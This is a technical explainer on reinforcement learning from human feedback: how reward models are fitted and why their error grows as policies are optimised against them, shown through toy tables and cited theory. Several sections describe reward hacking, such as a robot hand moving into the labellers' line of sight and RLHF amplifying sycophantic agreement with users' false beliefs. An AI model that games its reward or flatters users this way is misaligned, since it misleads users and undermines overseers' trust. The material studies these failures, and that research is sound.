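# How policy optimisation changes reward-model error, and why the error depends on training history

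## Reward models, policies and the usual three suspects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They collect judgements on a sample of outputs and fit a second model to predict those judgements. Then they train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

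The policy is the model in training, and it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A second model, the reward model, scores these outputs because human judgement is scarce. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran each policy through two million outputs in training but had only about 60,000 human comparisons for their summarisation tasks, so the reward model had to cover the rest. Because training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs from a different policy than the one whose outputs people judged.

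### From sampled outputs to scores

The process starts with a policy, usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned on human-written examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) used about 13,000 prompts for this step. They then sampled several outputs for each prompt in a larger set and had contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred output. Most of the comparisons came from supervised policies, and the rest came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

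To get from pairs to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden true reward r\*(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

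A difference of zero means a coin toss, and a difference of 1 means that people pick the better output about 73% of the time. The reward model r̂ is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where y_w is the output that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, so an output that the starting policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the fit.

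The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72% accuracy, compared with just under 70% for held-out labellers. The small drop suggests that the reward models generalise to new labellers, but the outputs still came from the same source, so the test could not show how accurate the reward models would be once the policy had changed.

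### Only differences count

Adding 100 to the score of every output for a given prompt does not change the loss, because the 100 cancels in each difference. The constant can be different for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function f(x) of the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy under the training objective described below.

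It follows that r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y), the obvious definition of the error on one output, has no meaning by itself. Preference data leave it free to take any value. What the data do constrain is the error on a difference between two outputs to the same prompt:

$$\big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big]$$

A policy's mean score is likewise not very informative until one subtracts the starting policy's mean score on the same prompts, which removes the constants. Developers therefore pick a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the initial policy's average score to zero so that they could compare reward models.

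(The units are a separate nuisance. If labellers are noisy in the way Bradley and Terry supposed, the frequency of their disagreements fixes the scale of the scores. In experiments where the better output wins every comparison, that information is gone, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale their reward models afterwards on a validation set with graded labels.)

### Training the policy

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximise

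$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far π has moved from π₀. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples outputs from the policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones somewhat more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, each round of samples comes from the current policy. Each round's scores therefore change which outputs need scoring in later rounds.

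The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(x,y)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula starts with the starting policy's probabilities and shifts them towards responses the reward model scores higher, more strongly as the optimisation strength λ increases. Adding a constant f(x) to the scores multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. PPO only approximates this solution, but the formula is a good guide to what training pushes the policy towards.

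*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for penalising the policy's movement. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. How well it does the second is open to doubt. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, though they warn that the result could be sensitive to their settings.

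Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimise against a reward model and requires no training. Researchers draw n outputs from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, so best-of-1,000 is about 6 nats away. Researchers often use this method because it is simple and easy to repeat.

### Overoptimisation, and how to see it

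Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimisation the summaries improved. Under stronger optimisation people liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Overoptimisation means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. The term does not cover cases where the true reward only levels off. Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and much of the literature classes it as "reward hacking".

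Experiments with human judges are expensive, since every point on such a curve needs fresh labels. Gao and colleagues got round this by taking the humans out. They declared a large reward model with 6 billion parameters to be the truth, the "gold" reward model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. On these labels they trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the small ones. At any point they could run the gold model over the policy's outputs and read off the true reward. (Ziegler and colleagues had already done something similar on a small scale, with a classifier of product reviews in place of the labeller.)

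The design has become standard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it from openly available models and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimisation across model sizes and methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

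Experiments with a gold model cannot measure the gap between labels and intentions. If people prefer answers that only look right, human labels will contain that mistake, but a gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble a person. The curves from such experiments are therefore best read as showing the part of the problem that would remain if labels perfectly recorded what people want.

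### The three suspects

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the method's difficulties into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Everyday explanations of why a trained policy scores well but behaves badly fall into roughly the same three groups.

One explanation is too much optimisation. The summarisation experiment fits this explanation well, because the same reward model improved the summaries under light optimisation and ruined them under strong optimisation. The remedy is to raise β or stop training sooner.

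Another possible cause is that the reward model was poor to begin with. It may be too small, or it may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters would reproduce the true reward. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 63% of the time. The remedy in this case would be a bigger or better reward model.

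Another possible cause is poor data: too few comparisons, careless labelling, or labels that recorded something other than what people wanted. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The labellers saw flat images and could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was only in front of it, so training produced a hand that moved into their line of sight. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have given the same result.

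All three explanations are sensible, and each has real cases behind it. But they are hard to keep apart. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true reward one can gain from M comparisons if the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. In their simplified model, where true rewards follow a bell curve, the best attainable gain grows as

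$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once K passes roughly log M, increasing it further cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. The same K can therefore be too much optimisation for a small dataset and too little for a large one. More data help only slowly, since the data term grows about 1.4-fold when M goes from 600 to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With their smallest reward model, the highest true reward followed the predicted curve closely (R² of 0.992), but a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (0.990). That fit is better evidence that growth is slow than that the square root is right, although their tests on larger reward models did favour the square root.

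### One number for the error?

Two of the three explanations treat the reward model's quality as fixed before policy optimisation begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review written from a statistical perspective, separates two properties that these explanations conflate: how well a reward model predicts the existing labels, and whether it stays reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation moves the policy towards.

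*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how far apart they can be. For one prompt, the starting policy produces output A with probability 0.49, B with 0.49 and C with 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. If, for simplicity, that feature is 0 for A and B and 1 for C, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. C is the worst output and scores highest, but it is rare under the starting policy. The table below shows the results of putting these scores into the formula for π_λ. The last column is the chance that the reward model correctly orders two different outputs drawn from the policy.

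| Optimisation strength λ | Probability of C | Mean score | Mean true acceptability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | under 0.1% |

The third and fourth columns are overoptimisation in miniature. The last column is the odd one. Nobody touched the reward model between the rows, and its three scores are the same throughout, yet it is 92% accurate or 8% accurate depending on which policy supplies the pairs. (At λ = 20 the policy is still better than where it started, so low accuracy on a policy's own outputs does not by itself prove that training did harm.)

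Using only three outputs exaggerates the swing, but a similar swing happens with real text. Stiennon and colleagues compared human judgement with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised policies, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. The team's learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained policies.

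A reward model's error depends on which policy's outputs it is measured on and how training produced that policy, so any single figure for the error must specify both. The table shows how the error depends on the policy in a toy case, but for real policies this has to be measured. The effect of training history is harder to pin down. Distance from the starting policy is not an adequate summary of that history, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for a comparable amount of optimisation. Once developers refit the reward model on outputs from the policy it helped to train, its scores also depend on earlier policies.

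## How optimising a frozen reward model changes its error

The average error of a frozen reward model changes only because training changes which outputs the policy produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimisation to this shift. If training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a short calculation gives the rate at which the average error changes.

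### The rate of change

For a single prompt, which the notation omits, the optimal policy π_λ is the starting policy π₀ multiplied by e^{λr̂} and divided by Z(λ), the average of e^{λr̂} under π₀. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves that this optimum is unique. Because the weight depends only on the score, an excellent output and a terrible one with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the starting policy.

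Let g be any property of an output, such as its length or its true reward. Its average under π_λ is the starting policy's average of g·e^{λr̂}, divided by Z(λ). Differentiating that quotient gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g\,\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g,\hat r)$$

where the second term comes from the derivative of Z. The covariance is positive when g tends to be high on the same outputs as the score. The subscript matters here, because the covariance runs over the outputs that the policy produces at its present strength, and these are not the outputs that people labelled.

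Write e = r̂ − r\* for the error. Putting the score, the error and the true reward in place of g gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\hat r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[e]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(e,\hat r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r^*]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r^*,\hat r)$$

A variance is never negative, so the mean score never falls. The rates of change of true reward and error add up to that variance, so every increase in the score is part real improvement and part growth in error. True reward stops rising when its covariance with the score reaches zero, and at that point any further increase in the score is entirely error. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for a sampling method that draws n outputs and picks one with probability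 proportional to e^{λr̂}. They call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm for finding it needs a set of scored outputs that have also been labelled with true rewards.

(Covariances ignore constants, so the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores drops out. With many prompts, the right quantity is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A correlation over one big pile of outputs partly reflects which prompts are easy, and the policy does not choose its prompts.)

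Since the score is true reward plus error, Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r\*). Even an error uncorrelated with true reward therefore grows under optimisation, at a rate equal to its variance. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most. If error and true reward are independent under π₀, they stay independent under π_λ, because e^{λ(r\*+e)} splits into one factor for each. True reward then changes at the rate Var(r\*), which cannot be negative, so independent noise makes the scores too optimistic without causing overoptimisation. True reward falls only if the reward model overrates bad outputs relative to good ones by enough that Cov(e, r\*) is below −Var(r\*).

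The covariance can also change sign along the way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with a version of the formula for the whole change at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\,e^{\lambda\hat r}\big)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

In their case, g indicates whether a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation the average matters less, because the weights grow exponentially with score and the highest-scoring replies get most of the weight. A few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can then make agreement more common even if correcting replies score higher on average. A test under weak optimisation might therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will eventually become more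 or less common.

### A rare output with a high score

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs for a prompt. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is bad and rare but gets the highest score from the reward model. Their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. It scores A and B correctly and overrates C by 9.

| λ | Probability of C | Mean score | Expected error | Mean true reward | Covariance of true reward and score | KL from start (nats) |
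|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.180 | 0.062 | 0.118 | −0.007 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.398 | 0.40 | −0.003 | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 65% | 2.74 | 5.8 | −3.07 | −4.3 | 4.0 |

Expected error grows by a factor of about 650 from the top row to the bottom. True reward peaks where the covariance crosses zero, near λ = 0.48, just before the second row. At that point C makes up about one output in 150, so someone who read a hundred outputs would more likely than not see no C and have no reason to stop optimising.

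The correlation between true reward and score is +0.63 under the starting policy and −0.66 at λ = 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where the reward-hacking policy makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers rarely do this, so a developer can learn little about this behaviour from the good correlation between proxy and true reward under human driving.

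It is tempting to think that a sufficiently rare mistake is harmless. But rarity helps only logarithmically. C overtakes B at λ = 1.5, and if C were a thousand times rarer it would still overtake B at λ = 3.8. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a general version, in which bad outputs have total probability ε and the reward model scores them γ above the good ones. The bad outputs take over half the policy's probability at

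$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

Making bad outputs ten times rarer thus adds only about 2.3/γ to the optimisation strength that the policy can withstand. In this setup the true reward of a bad output is −1, so the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is ε(1+γ)². This error can be arbitrarily small, and it is almost no help in predicting the effect of strong optimisation.

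The example with three outputs is extreme. Khalaf and colleagues tested a more realistic case, with 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that equalled the true reward except at the top of its range, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

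They also state a theorem that a bounded true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation strengthens, but this is too strong as stated. It fails if we change C's true reward to 0 and add a fourth output with a starting probability of one in a billion, a score of 8 and a true reward of 2. True reward then rises to about 0.26, falls to about 0.09 and climbs towards 2. The theorem does hold if true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, which may well be the common case. But zero covariance marks a local turning point, and the formula doesn't guarantee that true reward is highest there.

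### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty puts a price on distance from the starting policy but sets no maximum. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the relation between the two:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\hat r)$$

The distance never shrinks as λ grows, and its growth rate depends on how spread out the scores are. In the example, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.18 nats, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3.8. Dividing the earlier rates by the distance's growth rate gives the change per nat. The mean score rises by 1/λ per nat, so each further nat raises it less, and true reward changes by Cov(r\*, r̂)/(λ Var(r̂)) per nat, which can be negative.

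What a small KL divergence does guarantee is that rare things stay fairly rare. If some kind of output has probability q under the starting policy and p under the trained one, then

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

If KL divergence is limited to 0.2 nats, an output that started at 0.1% can reach at most about 6% (in the table it reaches 4.5%). This limits how often the output occurs, but expected harm also depends on how bad the output is. If the true reward of C were −500 instead of −5, the scores, the policies and the KL column would not change, but mean true reward would fall from −0.40 at the start to −3.3 at λ = 0.5, where the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats.

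*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the extreme case of heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing outputs with scores above some huge t about 1/t of the time. True reward can stay unchanged. If a quantity is light-tailed, a bound on KL divergence limits how far its mean can move, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For the KL penalty to protect true reward, the harms, rather than the scores, must therefore be light-tailed.

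Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores, though one plot for the larger model on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and the mean score would rise by less than 0.03. They did not search the whole space of strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Still, runaway scores at tiny KL do not look like the main danger for models of this kind.

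The dependence between error and quality looks like the bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward fell instead, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true reward were not independent. An error that averages zero at every level of true reward doesn't guarantee unlimited gains either. If scores are noisy for middling outputs and exact for excellent ones, strong optimisation picks middling outputs whose scores are too high by chance, and the gain in true reward stays limited however weak the penalty is.

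### The present policy and the route to it

If the reward model is frozen and training reaches the optimum, the starting policy, the scores and λ fully determine the final policy, and therefore the error. A developer who trains straight to λ = 1 ends with the same expected error, 0.40, as one who overshoots to λ = 2, then raises β and trains back to λ = 1. Training in stages doesn't change the result either. For example, training to λ = 0.5, taking the result as the new reference policy and training by another 0.5 gives exactly the policy for λ = 1, because the exponents add.

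Some idealised algorithms stay on this family of policies throughout training. One is *natural policy gradient*, a prototype for PPO. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that, with exact gradients and no penalty, each step adds η times an output's score to its logit, where η is the step size and the logit is the number that the policy exponentiates to get a probability. After t steps the policy is therefore π_λ with λ = ηt. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the continuous-time counterpart for training on right-or-wrong rewards, and finds that the path stays close to the family if the speed of learning varies a little. Under these assumptions, stopping early is equivalent to choosing a smaller λ. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that early stopping and the KL penalty had the same effect on true quality.

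Actual training runs don't follow the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates it only near convergence, and only if the policy can represent the optimum. Otherwise, the result depends on the path training takes, for several reasons.

Two runs against the same reward model can reach equal scores with different errors, for example when training stops early. The ordinary policy gradient scales the update to an output's logit by that output's current probability. On the first step of the example, it raises B's logit about 23 times as fast as C's, whereas exact reweighting raises C's logit four times as fast as B's. If training stops early, the policy trained with the ordinary gradient will therefore produce C much less often, and have less error, than the exactly reweighted policy at the same small gain in score.

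Limited search can also keep a run from reaching the optimum. There is about a 37% chance that the first 1,000 outputs from the starting policy contain no C. A run that never samples C is never trained on C's high score, and at λ = 2 it settles on a mixture of A and B with a true reward of 0.45 and no error. The optimum of the training objective at the same λ has a true reward of −3.07. Missing C helps here because C is a bad output, but missing a good output would hurt. Networks also cannot set the probability of every output separately, and *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) studies how policy gradients get stuck in local optima under such restrictions.

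Lost diversity can also make over-optimisation hard to reverse. By the formula, lowering λ from 2 back to 0.5 raises A's share of outputs from 20% to 84%. In practice, a policy that has almost stopped producing some kind of output has few samples from which to relearn it, so returning to λ = 0.5 may not restore the earlier policy.

None of this shows up in the KL divergence alone. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n reweights outputs by a power of their rank, so only the order of the scores matters, not their size. In the example, best-of-10 gives a true reward of 0.59 at a KL divergence of 0.89 nats. Exponential reweighting at the same divergence gives about −0.62, because it gives C's score of 4 much more weight than B's score of 1. The two methods can behave much more alike on real text. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable gold reward grows with the number of comparisons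 in the same way under both.

When developers refit the reward model, its scores depend on earlier policies, so even perfect optimisation no longer removes the effect of training history. If each stage also uses the previous policy as its reference, the policy after two stages is π₀ reweighted by exp(λ₁r̂₁ + λ₂r̂₂). The first reward model's errors therefore still affect the policy after developers have discarded that model.

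### Reweighting as a prediction problem

An average over the trained policy's outputs equals an average over the starting policy's outputs with each output weighted by e^{λr̂}/Z(λ). At λ = 2, the weights on A, B and C are 0.22, 1.6 and 646. An ordinary accuracy test on the starting policy's outputs weights them all equally, so an error on C counts 646 times as much in the trained policy's average as it does in the test.

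Dandapanthula and colleagues turn this into a bound. Compare the policy trained on r̂ with the one that developers would get by training on r\* at the same λ. The shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, measured with the true reward, is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\times C\times \mathrm{Var}_\rho(r^*-\hat r)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of outputs used to measure the error. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy on the path between those two policies to its probability under ρ. A small error on ρ is reassuring only if C is also small, and C can be enormous when ρ is the starting policy's distribution.

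*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to learn a reward model that is accurate under such weights, in a simplified setting called a *single-index model*. The inputs are high-dimensional random Gaussian vectors, and the true reward depends on only one hidden direction. A two-layer network has to find that direction, then fit the shape of the reward along it. The labels are noisy numbers, not comparisons.

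The natural training loss in this setting weights each squared error by e^{λr\*}, but that requires knowing the true reward already. Higuchi and colleagues study two substitutes: weighting by the observed label, and weighting by the score of an earlier, frozen proxy. They then split the gap in true reward between a target policy and the learned policy into three parts. One comes from using a different λ from the target's, one from cutting off extreme inputs to keep the mathematics under control, and one from errors in learning. For the last they prove

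$$|T_{\text{learn}}|\;\le\;2\lambda\,M\,D\,\min_c\,\big\|\hat r-r^*-c\big\|_\nu$$

where M is the largest absolute true reward in the allowed region, and the norm is the root-mean-square error under the weighted distribution ν. D measures how well ν covers the policies between the ideal and the learned one. The free constant c appears because, as before, only differences in reward affect the policy.

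The choice of λ therefore depends partly on how much data there is. A larger λ may match an ambitious target better, but it also raises the bound on the learning error. When the true reward has a simple quadratic peak and the labels supply the weights, the part of the bound due to limited data grows as λ^{1.375} and shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples. Doubling λ would then take about 45 times as many samples to keep that part constant, even if D did not change. These are upper bounds, and the actual effect of raising λ may be much smaller. Higuchi and colleagues use the bounds to define a set of admissible strengths, at which the learning error stays within a chosen tolerance, and pick the best strength from that set.

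Weighting by a proxy reduces the effective number of samples further. An imperfect proxy can put most of the weight on a narrow group of outputs that it wrongly favours, so the fit concentrates on that group. Developers usually rely on such a proxy, since they have reward-model scores for far more outputs than they have labels for.

Strong weighting can also be applied too early. Some exponential weighting helps the network find the hidden direction, because it reshapes the labels so that simpler correlations reveal it. But the guarantee holds only for λ below a ceiling that does not fall as the number of dimensions grows. Above that ceiling, a few misleading samples with high rewards may dominate before the network has learned the direction. The analysis therefore favours learning the features under mild weighting and fitting the final reward under stronger weighting. It assumes Gaussian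 inputs and perfect policy optimisation, so for language models it indicates the sign of these effects more reliably than their size.

Such weighting applies only to outputs that have been labelled. If 1,000 labelled outputs happen to include no C, the weight of 646 is never used, and the reward model's score for C is still extrapolated from the labels on A and B.

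## Why more data from the starting policy may not remove the error

If developers labelled enough of the starting policy's outputs, they would eventually find C, and a flexible reward model could then learn how bad it is. A less flexible model might keep misjudging C no matter how many labels they collected.

To tell the two situations apart, let L_π(r) be the expected loss of a reward function r on pairs of outputs from a policy π. Developers fit r̂ to a finite sample of pairs from the starting policy π₀. With unlimited pairs from π₀ they would get r₀, the best fit in the reward model's family of functions. Let r_π be the best fit in the same family on pairs from the current policy π. The excess loss of r̂ on the current policy's pairs, compared with the true reward, is then a sum:

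$$L_\pi(\hat r)-L_\pi(r^*)=\underbrace{L_\pi(\hat r)-L_\pi(r_0)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{L_\pi(r_0)-L_\pi(r_\pi)}_{\text{shift error}}+\underbrace{L_\pi(r_\pi)-L_\pi(r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

More data from the starting policy reduces only the sampling error. The shift error comes from using the reward model that best fits one policy's outputs to score another's. The approximation error remains even when developers fit the model to the outputs it will score, and only a richer family of reward models removes it. If the family contains the true reward and the starting policy gives every output some probability, r₀ and r_π both equal r\* up to a constant for each prompt, and only sampling error is left.

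Training the policy changes which pairs of outputs come up, but not which output people would choose from a given pair. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels does not. Here an input is a prompt with two outputs, and the label is a person's choice between them.

### When the family contains the true reward

Suppose that a summary's true reward depends only on its length and equals x − x²/10, where x is the length in tens of words. This reward peaks at 50 words. The starting policy's lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 words and a standard deviation of 10. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that labellers give each summary a noisy score instead of comparing two summaries.

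If the reward model can represent any parabola, it can represent the true reward. With enough labels on summaries of around 20 words, it will then correctly predict how good an 80-word summary is, even though the starting policy almost never writes one. But the curve must be fitted precisely, because small errors in it grow with distance from the data.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out how many labels this takes. They study ordinary maximum likelihood, the method developers use to fit reward models, and show that with n labels its excess loss on the new inputs is at most about

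$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a label on the old or the new inputs reveals about each parameter. The trace is large if predictions on the new inputs depend on parameters that the old inputs reveal little about. In the length example it is 3 for the starting policy's own summaries and 759 for a policy that averages 80 words, so equally good predictions take about 250 times as many labels.

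No other method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, as Ge and colleagues also prove. Reweighting the old labels to resemble the new inputs would only make the estimate noisier. Their theorems assume a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have, and a minimum number of labels. For logistic regression, the closest of their examples to a reward model, that minimum grows as d⁴(1+r⁶), where d is the number of features and r the size of the shift. (They say that it may be higher than necessary.)

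### When the family does not contain it

Suppose the reward model is a straight line, r̂ = θx. On summaries from a policy with mean length μ, the best-fitting slope is 1 − μ/5. The starting policy has μ = 2, so the best-fitting slope is 0.6, and more labels from that policy don't change it. Training the policy against this reward model moves the mean length to 2 + 0.6λ and leaves the spread unchanged.

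| λ | Mean length (words) | Mean true reward | Slope fitted to starting policy | Slope fitted to current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 15 | 110 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

At 80 words, the frozen reward model pushes the policy towards longer summaries, while the best line for the policy's current summaries would push it towards shorter ones. The table contains no sampling error.

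Ackermann and colleagues make this argument in general form. By definition, r_π has the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs, so L_π(r₀) ≥ L_π(r_π). More data from the starting policy brings r̂ closer to r₀, so r̂ is an *inconsistent* estimate of r_π, meaning that it does not converge to r_π even with unlimited data. The policy gradient then generally converges to the wrong direction, because r₀ takes the place of r_π. They add that the two losses are typically equal only at the first training step. This depends on their assumption that the true human reward lies outside the reward model's family. If it were inside, the losses would stay equal throughout training.

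Ge and colleagues think the well-specified case is approximately right for large modern models. But misspecification is hard to avoid in Ackermann and colleagues' own experiments. Most of their reward models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters and imitate a gold model with 8 billion. Their labels also always favour the output with the higher gold score, while the Bradley–Terry model can't give a preference probability of exactly 1 for any finite difference in scores.

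A more flexible family reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study kernel ridge regression, a method whose families range from straight lines to very flexible curves. They prove that the fit converges to the family's best approximation of the truth, as measured with the training loss's weighting of the inputs. The weighting therefore does not affect the final answer when the family contains the truth. Different weightings do lead to different answers when, for example, the truth has a jump and the family contains only smooth functions, even if the model's complexity can grow with the data.

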